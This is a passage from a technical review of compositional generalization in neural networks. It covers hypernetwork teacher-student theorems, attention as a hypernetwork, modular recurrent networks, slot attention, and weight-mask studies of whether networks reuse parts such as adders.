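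| Teacher, module 2 | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
| Student, module 1 | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| Student, module 2 | $x_4$ | $x_3$ |

If each training task uses only one module, the student is always right. Both networks compute $\psi(x_1)+\psi(x_2)$ for module 1 and $\psi(x_3)+\psi(x_4)$ for module 2. But when a new task adds the two modules together, the teacher computes

$$\psi(x_1+x_3)+\psi(x_2+x_4)$$

while the student computes

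$$\psi(x_1+x_4)+\psi(x_2+x_3).$$

If the units are ReLUs and the input has $x_1 = 1$, $x_3 = -1$ and zeros elsewhere, the teacher outputs 0 and the student outputs 1. Changing the proportions doesn't help, because no unit in the student takes both $x_1$ and $x_3$ as inputs.

A training task that blended both modules would have exposed the mismatch. In the six-module example, the blends of 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 force those three modules to order their hidden units the same way, and the other two blends do the same for modules 4, 5 and 6. No training task blends a module from one group with a module from the other. With 16 hidden units, there are about 21 trillion ways to order one group relative to the other, and only one of them works. Adding blends of modules 3 and 4 to the training tasks gives all six modules the same order. The student can then solve the blend of 1 and 6 and the other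 nine pairs missing from training.

A similar mismatch may explain why the chain networks failed on SQOOP.

### The theorem

The theorem has three main conditions:

- **Compositional support:** every module appears in at least one training task.
- **Connected support:** the training combinations link all the modules, so that a chain of shared modules leads from any combination to any other.
- **No surplus capacity:** the student has as many modules and hidden units as the teacher, and no more.

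It also assumes that the inputs cover the whole input space, that there are no more modules than input dimensions, and that the teacher's weights avoid certain special cases. A student with zero error on the training tasks can then reach zero error on every mixture, including mixtures of more modules than any training task contained. If any of the three conditions fails, a student can fit all the training tasks and still get new combinations wrong.

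It may seem odd that extra capacity could hurt, but Schug and colleagues give a simple example. The teacher has a single hidden unit and three modules with weights $A$, $B$ and $C$, and the training tasks blend 1 with 2 and 2 with 3. A student with three hidden units can fit them like this:

| Student's unit | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A$ | $B$ | 0 | 1 |
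| 2 | 0 | $B$ | $C$ | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | $B$ | 0 | −1 |

On a blend of modules 1 and 2, units 2 and 3 cancel out and unit 1 gives the right answer. On a blend of modules 2 and 3, units 1 and 3 cancel out and unit 2 gives the right answer. The student has in effect memorized each training pair in its own unit. On a blend of modules 1 and 3, it computes $\psi(Ax)+\psi(Cx)$ instead of $\psi(Ax+Cx)$. A student with more modules than training tasks can take a similar shortcut by using one module per task.

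The number of training tasks can be small. Linking $M$ modules in pairs takes at least $M-1$ pairs, and the theorem requires three tasks with randomly drawn proportions for each pair, so the number of tasks grows linearly with $M$. For 32 modules that makes 93 tasks, compared with 906,192 possible combinations of six modules. However, each task must have enough examples to determine the teacher's output for every input.

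The theorem guarantees only that the student's modules are related to the teacher's by an invertible linear transformation, along with a reordering of the hidden units and possible changes of sign. Each student module therefore doesn't have to match one of the teacher's. For example, one student module could be the sum of teacher modules 1 and 2, and another their difference. Half the sum of those two student modules gives teacher module 1, and half their difference gives teacher module 2. Such a student would generalize perfectly without any specialization. A network can therefore score poorly on specialization measures like those of Mittal and colleagues even if it has found the structure of a task.

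The theorem describes what a perfect student must be like, but not how to train one. Schug and colleagues say they can't guarantee that gradient descent will reach zero error, and the result doesn't cover students trained on only a limited number of examples.

### Tests of the conditions

In their closest test of the theory, teachers had six modules and 16 hidden units, and training continued until the student's error was below $10^{-7}$. The researchers measured recovery with a score called module alignment. After applying the best linear transformation, they matched each of the teacher's hidden units to the student unit with the most similar weights. The score is the similarity of the worst-matched pair, and 1 means full recovery. Alignment was high when the training combinations linked all the modules and noticeably lower when they did not.

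A little surplus capacity helped, because students of exactly the teacher's size had trouble reaching a low enough error. Larger surpluses reduced alignment, but only when the tasks blended modules in fixed, equal proportions. With 16 times the teacher's modules and 32 times its hidden units, alignment was between 0.67 and 0.72, and changing the strength of weight decay didn't fix it. Doubling the number of modules to 32 times the teacher's raised alignment to between 0.80 and 0.83, so alignment didn't fall steadily as size increased. When the proportions varied continuously, surplus capacity did no apparent harm. Presumably training then tends toward the solutions that recombine well, even though others fit equally well.

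### Learning from limited examples

The main experiments used larger teachers that generated the weights of several layers. For each task, the student inferred the mixture from 256 examples, then updated its modules based on its error on another 256. This is a form of meta-learning, which means learning across many tasks in order to adapt quickly to each one, and it directly rewards some generalization.

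The comparison included two monolithic methods with similar numbers of parameters. MAML learns starting values for an ordinary network and then adjusts all its parameters for each new task. ANIL adjusts only the last layer and shares the others across all tasks. The comparison also included two kinds of hypernetwork student, a linear one like the teacher and a nonlinear one that passes the task's code through several layers before producing weights.

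The table shows accuracy with eight teacher modules when training tasks combined one or two of them. An answer counts as correct if the largest of the student's eight outputs is in the same position as the teacher's largest output.

| Tasks | ANIL | MAML | Linear hypernetwork | Nonlinear hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 60.0% | 61.3% | 89.9% | 96.9% |
| Unseen combinations of two modules | 59.8% | 60.5% | 87.5% | 95.9% |
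| Combinations of four modules | 59.8% | 60.0% | 82.6% | 77.8% |
| Combinations of eight modules | 58.6% | 58.0% | 60.6% | 33.1% |

The hypernetworks did almost as well on unseen pairs as on training tasks. The student networks had four times as many modules and hidden units as the teacher, so the theorem does not guarantee this result.

Schug and colleagues conclude that modular architectures generalize compositionally in this setting, unlike monolithic ones. But the monolithic methods, ANIL and MAML, also lost very little accuracy on unseen pairs. They did badly because they never learned the training tasks well, so their problem was more in fitting the data than in recombining parts. The hypernetworks also had an advantage because they were built like the teacher. Redhardt and colleagues later found that plain networks can succeed on similar tasks at a larger scale.

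The bottom rows of the table show a limit that the theorem doesn't predict. A student that had fully recovered the modules could blend all eight, but the nonlinear hypernetwork was far less accurate than the monolithic methods on tasks that required this. Training on combinations of up to four modules raised its accuracy to 84.4%. Preliminary experiments suggested that taking more steps to infer the mixture helps somewhat, so part of the problem may be finding the right mixture rather than the modules themselves.

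Coverage affected the results as the theory predicts. After training only on single-module tasks, which leaves the modules unlinked, both hypernetworks scored about 30% on pairs of modules, compared with 57% for ANIL and 49% for MAML. They also did worse than the monolithic methods when the test tasks used a module absent from training.

In another comparison, the training tasks included each of eight modules alone, plus either 16 pairs that linked all eight or the 12 pairs within two separate groups of four. After training on the linked pairs, a simple linear formula could recover the teacher's mixture almost perfectly from the student's, even for new combinations. After training on the separate groups, the formula was much less accurate.

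Schug and colleagues report that the number of training tasks needed in practice appears to scale unfavourably with the number of teacher modules. Most of their experiments trained on three-quarters of all combinations, far more than the minimum in the theorem.

### Preferences and goals

Two further experiments replaced the teacher with tasks in small grid worlds, where the correct answers no longer came from a mixture of network weights. In the first, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid collected coloured objects. Each task blended up to three of eight preference modules, which determined how much reward each colour gave. The student was given optimal behaviour in 16 layouts and predicted the value of each action in 16 new ones. Both hypernetworks had lower errors than ANIL and MAML on unseen blends of preferences. Their errors rose when the training tasks split the preferences into two groups and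 never blended across them, or when they left one preference out.

The other experiment used goals in 11 × 11 mazes. Each goal combined one of five mazes, one of five target objects, one of two actions to perform on the object and one of four quadrants where the object would be, for 200 goals in total. The students trained on 150 of them. They saw one demonstration of each new goal and had to predict the best actions from a different starting position. The hypernetworks again did better than the monolithic methods on the held-out goals. When one quadrant never appeared in training, the hypernetworks' accuracy fell by more than that of ANIL and MAML, which suggests that their advantage came from reusing parts of goals. Surplus capacity did little or no harm in either experiment.

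Modules can be combined in ways other than blending weights, and the theorem doesn't apply to tasks that carry out one operation after another. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) tested such sequences on ARC-1D, a set of puzzles about rows of coloured cells. Its hypernetwork learned operations like "mirror" and "fill" separately, then had to mirror a row and fill the result. Giving the hypernetwork a label for each task raised accuracy on familiar tasks but lowered it on new ones, compared with a version given only examples. Exact solutions were harder to get for these sequences than for single operations left out of training.

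### Attention as a hypernetwork

Most people who use a hypernetwork don't know it, because transformers contain one. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, show this by rearranging the formula for attention, the operation through which each position in a transformer's input takes in information from the others. A transformer has several attention heads. Head $h$ computes a score $a_{hqk}$ for how much position $q$ should take from position $k$, and transforms the information with its own weights, $W_h^{\text{value}}$ and then $W_h^{\text{out}}$. The output at position $q$ is

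$$\sum_k \left( \sum_h a_{hqk}\, W_h^{\text{out}} W_h^{\text{value}} \right) x_k$$

The part in brackets has the same form as $W(z)$, with the heads' weights as the modules and the scores as the mixture. A transformer computes its scores directly from the input, so it doesn't need gradient descent to find the mixture for a new task.

This follows from algebra, so it is true of any transformer with several heads, whether or not training makes use of it. To find out whether it does, the researchers trained transformers from scratch on two kinds of task. The first used fuzzy logic, which has values between 0 and 1. In it, "and" takes the smaller value, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. Each task joined several terms with "or", and the network had to infer the function from examples in its input. The second, SRAVEN, imitates a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle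 is a 3 × 3 grid of panels with four numbers in each panel, and the numbers change along each row according to four rules drawn from a set of eight. The network sees eight panels and has to predict all four numbers in the ninth.

Large enough standard transformers trained on enough data solved about 80% of SRAVEN puzzles with unseen combinations of rules. The attention scores in the last layers also showed which rule the network was applying, even on those new combinations. Networks with only one head, which cannot mix heads, did noticeably worse. On the logic tasks, all the networks handled new combinations of familiar terms if they had enough examples, but none could handle terms missing from training.

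The researchers also built HYLA, a variant that strengthens the hypernetwork by adding a nonlinear step to the network that the scores configure and rescaling the scores across heads. The table compares HYLA with standard (softmax) attention on held-out combinations. The logic scores are $R^2$ values, where 1 is perfect, with 70% of combinations held out.

| | Fuzzy logic | SRAVEN |
|---|---|---|
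| Standard attention | 0.63 | 56.6% |
| HYLA | 0.81 | 69.1% |
| HYLA without the nonlinear step | 0.85 | 56.5% |

Schug and colleagues expected the nonlinear step to help because it lets each module do more. The SRAVEN results fit this, since removing the step eliminated the whole benefit. On fuzzy logic, however, HYLA did at least as well without the step, and it still scored 0.79 when the rescaling was removed too. The gain there seems to come from HYLA's remaining change, which applies the mixture separately to each of the two sets of weights. Each network was run three times and results varied widely between runs, so the smaller gaps in the logic column may be due to chance.

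In separate SRAVEN experiments, *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* (2024) also found that HYLA did significantly better than standard attention on the harder combinations, but not much better on simpler tasks.

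## Separate modules for objects and processes in images and video

Schug and colleagues knew that their tasks contained modules because another network had generated the data from them. Real scenes aren't generated this way, but they consist of objects, and most of the time each object moves without affecting the others. Some of the best evidence for learned modules comes from networks designed around this fact.

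### Recurrent modules that compete for the input

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running state. Normally every part of the state can influence every other part at every step, even when the sequence comes from separate processes, such as balls that interact only when they collide. With $k$ completely independent processes, a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of the connections within the state should be zero (five-sixths for six processes), and an ordinary recurrent network has to learn these zeros from data.

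Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, instead divided the state among several small recurrent modules with separate parameters. At each step, the network does the following:

1. Each module compares its own state with the parts of the current input and with a blank made of zeros, and divides its attention among them.
2. The modules that give the blank the least attention win. The designer chooses how many can win, for example four of six.
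3. The winners read the input and update their states. The other modules keep theirs unchanged.
4. The winners also read from the states of all the modules, including those that lost.

In one task, the network received ten digits followed by blank inputs, and then had to reproduce the digits. Training used 50 blank steps and testing used 200. The modular network's error stayed at 0.00, while the error of an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, rose from 0.00 to 3.56 and a transformer's rose to 0.54. A module that ignores blank inputs can keep the digits through any number of blank steps.

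Most of this gain didn't require several modules, though. A version with a single module, which had no competition but could attend to its own state, had an error of only 0.2. Competition mattered more with several modules, since versions with two to six modules and no competition had errors between 0.7 and 2.9.

In another test, the network read images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel. The training images were 14 pixels wide and the test images were larger, so the test sequences were longer.

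| Accuracy by image width | 16 pixels | 19 pixels | 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| LSTM | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

The lead at 19 pixels is about 20 percentage points with four active modules but disappears with five, so the benefit depended on the designer choosing the right number.

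Goyal and colleagues also changed the number of objects. They trained networks on videos of four bouncing balls and tested them on six to eight, and vice versa. After seeing 15 frames, each network had to predict the next 35, using its own predictions as input. The modular network predicted the motion better than an LSTM in both directions, and doubling the LSTM from 256 to 512 units barely changed the gap. In another task, networks learned to imitate an expert controlling a simulated running robot. When noise disturbed the robot's joints, the LSTM's reward fell from 5,400 to 2,500. The reward of a modular network with three of its six modules active fell from 5,300 to 3,800. With all six active it fell to 2,700, so most of the robustness came from the competition between modules.

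It is less clear that the modules came to represent separate objects. To check, Goyal and colleagues gave each of six modules its own horizontal strip of the picture and let four be active at once. Early in training, the active modules tended to be the ones whose strips contained the four balls. This match weakened as the predictions improved, so good predictions didn't require it to last. Goyal and colleagues suggest that it weakened because predictable motion doesn't need constant attention. They also note that the shared decoder, which turned the modules' combined states into the output, could fail in a new environment even if the modules did not.

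### Slots that share their parameters

Separate parameters are a poor fit for interchangeable objects, because what one module learns about balls doesn't automatically reach the others. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, used the same parameters for every object but gave each object its own vector, called a slot. A slot therefore isn't a module in the sense used so far. The reusable part is the procedure that fills the slots:

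1. An image network turns the picture into feature vectors, one for each location.
2. The slots start with random values from one learned distribution.
3. The network computes a similarity score $M_{ij}$ between each location $i$ and each slot $j$, and turns the scores into attention weights.
4. Each slot takes a weighted average of the features and updates itself through a small recurrent network that all slots share.
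5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, three times in the experiments.

The attention weights are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{il}}}$$

where the sum runs over the slots. Each location thus has a total weight of 1 to divide among them, which makes the slots compete. If a location has scores of 2, 0 and 0 with three slots, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. As a slot comes to resemble one object, it wins more of that object's locations.

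Because all slots start from the same distribution and use the same format, any slot can hold any object, and a designer can add slots after training. The shared format also avoids the kind of mismatch that probably affected the chain networks on SQOOP.

To train the slots without labels, Locatello and colleagues had a decoder draw each slot separately and combine the drawings to reconstruct the original picture. On three datasets of simple scenes, they scored how well the slots' division of the picture matched the true objects, with 100 as a perfect match. The scores were 98.8, 91.3 and 99.5, compared with 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1 when an ordinary network filled the slots without competition. These scores measure how well a network separates objects, which is only part of generalizing to new combinations.

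### When slot models provably generalize

Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, worked out what else a model needs to generalize to new combinations of objects. In their autoencoder, an encoder turns a picture into slots and a decoder turns the slots back into the picture. Suppose every training picture shows a triangle and a circle at about the same height. Together, the pictures cover every height for each shape, but none has the triangle at the top and the circle at the bottom.

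The theorem requires the decoder to be additive:

$$\hat{f}(z) = \sum_{k} \varphi_k(z_k)$$

Here $\varphi_k$ draws slot $z_k$ on its own, and the decoder adds up the drawings. If it draws each shape correctly at every height, it must also draw the new combination correctly. The encoder has no such guarantee, because it receives the whole picture and has never processed one like this. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore mix slots from different training pictures into a new set $z'$, let the decoder draw it, and penalize the encoder $\hat{g}$ if it doesn't recover the same slots:

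$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat{g}(\hat{f}(z')) - z'\big\|^2$$

The model in effect creates unseen combinations and trains on them. Under the theorem's conditions, it separates the objects correctly in every combination. Additive autoencoders with this penalty also generalized in experiments on images with several objects.

The conditions are restrictive. Each pixel may depend on only one object at a time, which isn't the case when one object casts a shadow on another. The set of training combinations must also be convex, meaning that it includes every combination that lies between any two of its members. The decoder that Locatello and colleagues used isn't strictly additive, because how much each slot contributes to a pixel depends on the other slots.

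Separating the relevant factors is not enough without such constraints. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave networks the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a spot as separate inputs and trained them to draw it. This did not ensure that the networks could draw the spot at new combinations of coordinates, because later layers can mix what earlier layers kept separate.

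### Slots against strong general-purpose features

Large vision networks that turn any picture into useful features are now an alternative to slot models. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) compared two such networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, with slot versions built on top of them. They trained a small transformer on each set of features to answer questions about artificial scenes.

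One of their three artificial worlds has eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials, which makes 192 kinds of object. They reserved 20% of these for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20%, always with 40,000 images and about 42 questions per image. The table shows accuracy on scenes made of the reserved objects. The last column is for a transformer that received a list of each object's true properties. A transformer that received only the question scored about 42%.

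| Transformer and share of objects in training | DINOv2 features | Slots from DINOv2 | True properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 80% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 94.6% |
| Two layers, 40% | 58.8% | 71.2% | 89.0% |
| Two layers, 20% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 70.2% |
| Five layers, 80% | 85.4% | 82.5% | 99.2% |
| Five layers, 40% | 70.3% | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| Five layers, 20% | 55.4% | 55.5% | 76.2% |

Slots helped the two-layer transformer a great deal in this world, the most favourable to them of the three, but most of the advantage disappeared with five layers. On the hardest split in each of the three worlds, slots improved results by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points with two layers. With five layers, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 0.9. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are better when data, diversity or compute is limited, which fits the two-layer results better than the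 five-layer ones.

Slots do save compute. DINOv2 describes a picture with 256 vectors and the slot version uses seven, so each training step of the transformer takes about four times as much compute with the original features. In an artificial world of toy vehicles, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times the compute to match the slots' best accuracy and three times to finish 3.5 points ahead. However, these figures count only the transformer's compute. The slot versions had also been trained for 300,000 steps on images from the same world, while DINOv2's general-purpose features had not.

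The small number of vectors doesn't explain the whole benefit of slots. When a learned layer compressed the DINOv2 features to seven vectors, the two-layer transformer scored 68.4% on the easiest split, compared with 76.5% with slots.

Better vision can't remove all of the difficulty, as the last column of the table shows. After training on 20% of the objects, the five-layer transformer with the true properties answered 99.6% of questions about familiar objects correctly but only 76.2% about new ones, so it had trouble recombining the properties even with a perfect division of the scene. More varied training data helped all the models. About 16,000 images from the most varied set usually gave results at least as good as 40,000 from the next most varied set.

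Slots separate objects from one another, but a network can also separate the properties of a single object. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models* (2025) reports results for more than 5,000 vision networks. One design, Attribute Invariant Networks, improved accuracy on new combinations by 23.43% over the baselines while using 16% more parameters, whereas fully disentangled networks needed 600% more.

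### Modules that undo image corruptions

Modules can also correspond to processes that change a whole picture, like blurring. Invariance training, a common way to make a network robust to such changes, rewards the network for representing a picture the same way with and without the change. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) compared invariance training with separate modules.

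The study used six corruptions: changed contrast, blur, noise, inverted colours, rotation by 90 degrees and a swirl. Networks trained on clean pictures and pictures with one corruption, and then had to classify pictures with 160 combinations of two to six corruptions. The pictures were handwritten characters in 47 classes, CIFAR-10 photographs, and the faces of 388 people.

To build the modular version, Mason and colleagues first trained a network on clean pictures and froze it. They then trained one module per corruption to turn the network's internal representation of a corrupted picture into that of the clean one. For a picture that was both blurred and inverted, they applied both modules in turn.

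All the methods did nearly as well on single corruptions as a network trained and tested on clean pictures. On combinations, the modular network had the highest average accuracy except on faces with two corruptions, where invariance training narrowly beat it. Invariance training did only slightly better than ordinary training. Both worked fairly well for two or three corruptions but rarely beat chance with five or six. How similarly a network represented the single corruptions generally didn't predict its accuracy on combinations.

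The comparison gives the modular network an advantage, because the experimenters told it which corruptions each test picture contained and did not tell the other networks. The result therefore shows the value of a known decomposition more than of a learned one. Results also varied a lot between runs, mainly because the automatic choice of where to insert each module was unreliable. The main results come from one of three runs, and in another the modular network did substantially worse on faces. A different modular method, which cleaned the picture itself before classifying it, did relatively poorly on two or three corruptions but was often the best when there were more.

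### How the parts should communicate

Modules also need a way to exchange information. In the digit-copying task, the recurrent modules made errors even at the training length when they couldn't communicate. But Béna and Goodman found that too many connections between modules weaken specialization. Willems and colleagues argue that a modular network therefore needs a rule for which modules communicate, and they tested one based on synchrony. The rule draws on a disputed hypothesis in neuroscience that groups of neurons exchange information more effectively when their rhythms are aligned.

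Each module $k$ in their network has a phase $z_k$, a vector of length 1 that carries none of the module's content. The module receives

$$r_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j \neq k} m_j \,\langle z_j, z_k \rangle$$

where $m_j$ is the message from module $j$, $M$ is the number of other modules, and the inner product $\langle z_j, z_k \rangle$ measures how well the two phases align. A message counts fully if the phases point the same way, not at all if they are at right angles, and with its sign reversed if they are opposite. The phases shift as the modules' contents change, so the pattern of communication changes too.

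Freezing the phases of a trained network, or making them all equal, reduced its accuracy on the hardest SQOOP split from 72.9% to chance, so the trained network relied on changing phases. However, a version trained from scratch with ordinary attention between modules, which selects messages by content, reached 72.5%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Willems and colleagues credit the division into modules rather than synchrony. None of their retrained versions removed selective communication altogether, so it's unclear how much the network needs it.

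A stable division of the image mattered more. Without a learned preference for particular image regions, the modules did not exceed chance on SQOOP in any of five runs.

Restricting communication also reduced accuracy on a second dataset, Sort-of-CLEVR, whose questions are about relations between simple shapes. The network was 97.0% accurate on questions about two objects, close to FiLM's 98.9%, but only 78.9% accurate on questions about three, compared with 87.6% for FiLM and 82.9% for a transformer.

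## What ordinary networks learn without built-in modules

Training can produce specialized parts even in networks without built-in modules, as in the ReLU networks that formed groups of neurons for different contexts. Whether such parts would help with new combinations depends on whether the network keeps different functions separate and reuses the same part each time a function is needed. Researchers can check both by examining the internal parts of trained networks.

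### Weight masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a method for finding the weights that a network needs for one function. They train the network on a whole task and freeze its weights. Then they choose a function, such as addition, give every weight an on/off switch, and train only the switches on examples of that function. The switches minimize

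$$L(b \odot w) + \alpha \sum_i l_i, \qquad P(b_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

Here $w$ contains the frozen weights and $L$ is the error when the switches $b$ turn some of them off. Each $l_i$ sets the probability that weight $i$ stays on, and $\alpha$ sets the pressure to turn weights off. A weight stays on only if removing it would increase the error enough to outweigh that pressure. The final pattern of switches is called a mask. Switches can't rescale weights, which limits mask training's ability to build a new function from the frozen weights.

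The method works on weights because two functions can pass through the same neuron and still use different weights to do so.

Csordás and colleagues used masks to test whether networks specialize and reuse weights. A network specializes if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses weights if it performs the same function with the same weights wherever that function occurs. Their main check was to invert a mask, removing the weights found for one function, and see what the rest of the network could still do.

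### Learning the same addition twice

The test of specialization used a network that had to add or multiply two numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input selected the operation. The test of reuse used a network that had to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, each with its own inputs and outputs. One set of weights for addition would have been enough for both sums.

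Csordás and colleagues trained LSTMs and feedforward networks, in which signals pass through the layers once. In the two-sum task, the feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time because it could not have used the same weights for two sums at once. The table shows what remained after the researchers removed the weights found for one function.

| Network and task | Weights removed | Accuracy on that function | Accuracy on the other function |
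|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, add or multiply | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward, add or multiply | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM, add or multiply | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM, add or multiply | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Feedforward, two sums | First sum | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward, two sums | Second sum | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM, two sums | First sum | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, two sums | Second sum | 2% | 99% |

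The networks separated addition and multiplication only partly. With only the weights found for addition, both kinds of network added perfectly and almost never multiplied correctly. Given a multiplication problem in this state, the feedforward network tended to add the numbers. But the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between, so removing the weights for one operation usually ruined the other. Multiplication also needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so removing its weights did more damage.

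The networks learned the two sums almost entirely separately, even though both were the same operation on the same range of numbers. This wastes data, because an example of 37 + 45 in the first position doesn't help the network learn that sum in the second.

### Why the location of the inputs mattered

The networks shared more weights between different operations that used the same inputs and outputs than between identical operations that used separate ones. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing. To reuse one adder, a network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and then send each answer to the right output. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for moving information, so the weights that move it also change it. The first-layer weights for the two pairs start at different random values, so the number 37 produces unrelated patterns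 in the hidden layers depending on which pair it belongs to. Training puts little pressure on the network to align these patterns, since a second adder fits the data just as well.

A further experiment supports this explanation. After training, Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so the hidden layers had no way to distinguish the pairs. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in the hidden layers. One adder could therefore serve both pairs, and the method could detect that sharing.

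A mask finds only one set of weights sufficient for a task, though, and the hidden layers seem to contain several subnetworks that can each perform it. When Csordás and colleagues left the first and last layers intact and removed only the hidden weights found for one sum, accuracy stayed at about 90% on both sums. Spare capacity also makes duplication easy. Networks too small to fit a task well tended to share more weights, and in a test on scrambled digit images, sharing became common only when free weights ran out.

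If routing is the obstacle to reuse, a network with a built-in way of moving information should reuse its parts more. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found this kind of reuse in a small transformer. The model solved problems like $b=17$, $a=42$, $b+19=?$, with addition modulo 59. Its first attention layer linked each number to its variable, and its second brought the two numbers to the final position, where a block of neurons called an MLP added them. The state entering the MLP was nearly identical for "3 + 4" and for "$b$ + 4" when $b$ was 3, so the model used the same adder for both.

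Exoo and colleagues withheld about 30% of the 3,481 possible number pairs from training in every form, with and without variables. The transformer got 99.4% of these right. It also got 99.6% right when variables appeared in positions where they had never appeared in training.

The design made reuse likely, because the network had only one MLP and the numbers always reached it at the same position. Separate groups of neurons inside the MLP could still have learned separate adders, but they did not. The detailed analysis covers a single training run. Csordás and colleagues had also pointed out that attention can't solve every routing problem. To compute $a \times b \times c$, a standard transformer has to finish one multiplication before it can start the other, so a later layer has to learn to multiply again.

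### Commands in SCAN

Lake and Baroni tested their training method on SCAN, a benchmark they had introduced in 2018 that is the best-known test of new combinations. Networks must translate commands into sequences of actions, so "jump twice and look left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN LOOK. Different versions withhold different commands from training. In the "add jump" version, the training set contains "jump" only by itself, along with many combinations of other verbs, and the test set contains the combinations with "jump". The length version trains on short outputs and tests on longer ones.

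A transformer can represent a solution to SCAN, since *ALTA* (2024) gives a hand-written program for it that a transformer can run, but training does not reliably find one. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that transformers trained directly on SCAN did well on a random test set but failed on longer outputs and new templates. The difficulty depends heavily on the version of SCAN. T5, a pretrained language model, scored 98.3% on the "add jump" version but 5.2% on the length version, according to *On Conditional and Compositional Language Model Differentiable Prompting* (2023). Several methods achieve near-perfect scores, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that they add recombined examples to the training data or make drastic changes to the architecture.

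A network that fails on "jump twice" may have learned a general rule for "twice" without recognizing that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk", or it may never have learned a general rule. To tell these apart, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all kinds of commands, so that both learned to use "jump" correctly in combinations. They then trained masks on the restricted "add jump" training set. If a network handled "twice" the same way for every verb, the weights needed for "walk twice" and for "jump" alone should have been enough for "jump twice".

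They were not, and accuracy on the withheld combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half of the weights leading to the JUMP action. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to detect particular word patterns that call for JUMP. A network trained only on the restricted set would have no examples to learn those patterns from, which would explain why it fails.

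The conclusion may be somewhat too strong. The penalty removes every weight not needed for the restricted commands, and some of those weights may only have made a general rule more reliable in complicated sentences. The masked networks also did better on the withheld commands than networks trained on the restricted set alone, so they kept part of what they had learned from the combinations.

The same method produced similar results on school math questions, such as sorting numbers and differentiating polynomials. Masks trained on easy questions reduced accuracy on hard ones, even though the same rules applied to both.

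Masks can also reveal that a network contains a better solution than the one it normally uses. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained transformers to translate English sentences into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects. In one test, such phrases described indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat." The full network translated 47.0% of these sentences correctly, but removing some of its weights with a mask raised this to 91.4%. Kumon and Yanaka trained the mask on other sentences of the new kind and their correct translations, which would not be available in ordinary training. Even this subnetwork was not fully compositional, because it still translated many of the sentences correctly after the researchers erased its information about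 which phrases described indirect objects.

### Separate parts without reuse

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar method. Their networks had to pick the odd one out of four images. In one task, three images showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could learn this as a single pattern, or it could detect "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results.

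For each of these subroutines, Lepori and colleagues looked for a small subnetwork that could perform it but not the other, then removed that subnetwork. If the subroutines were separate, removing it should have harmed the targeted subroutine more than the other. They tested two standard image networks and BERT-Small, a small language model whose subroutines included checking whether a sentence's subject was singular and checking whether its verb was singular.

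The subnetworks performed their own subroutine significantly better than the other in all 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine, but removing them hurt one subroutine significantly more than the other in only 8. Removal is the stronger test, because a mask can find a subnetwork that performs a subroutine even in an untrained network with random weights, but removing that subnetwork did not produce the expected pattern. Some tasks gave mixed results. One image network used a small, separate subnetwork to check whether shapes were touching, but its ability to count shapes was more spread out.

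Lepori and colleagues chose the mask settings that produced the most uneven damage on validation data, and reused them on the untrained networks instead of choosing new ones. Both choices favour the positive result. Even so, in one image network, the results for three of the six subroutines did not differ significantly from those of untrained networks. Pretraining on ordinary text made the separation more consistent in BERT-Small, while pretraining on images made no clear difference.

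The results are compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues because the two studies mostly test different properties. Lepori and colleagues tested whether two different subroutines are separable. The networks that learned two separate adders would easily pass such a test because each adder works without the other, but these networks reuse nothing. Csordás and colleagues did not look for a subnetwork that performs one general operation in SCAN, such as repeating an action. Lepori and colleagues raise this point, but their experiments did not include SCAN either. Their networks also trained on all the combinations they were tested on, and Lepori and colleagues leave open whether separable subroutines help with new combinations.

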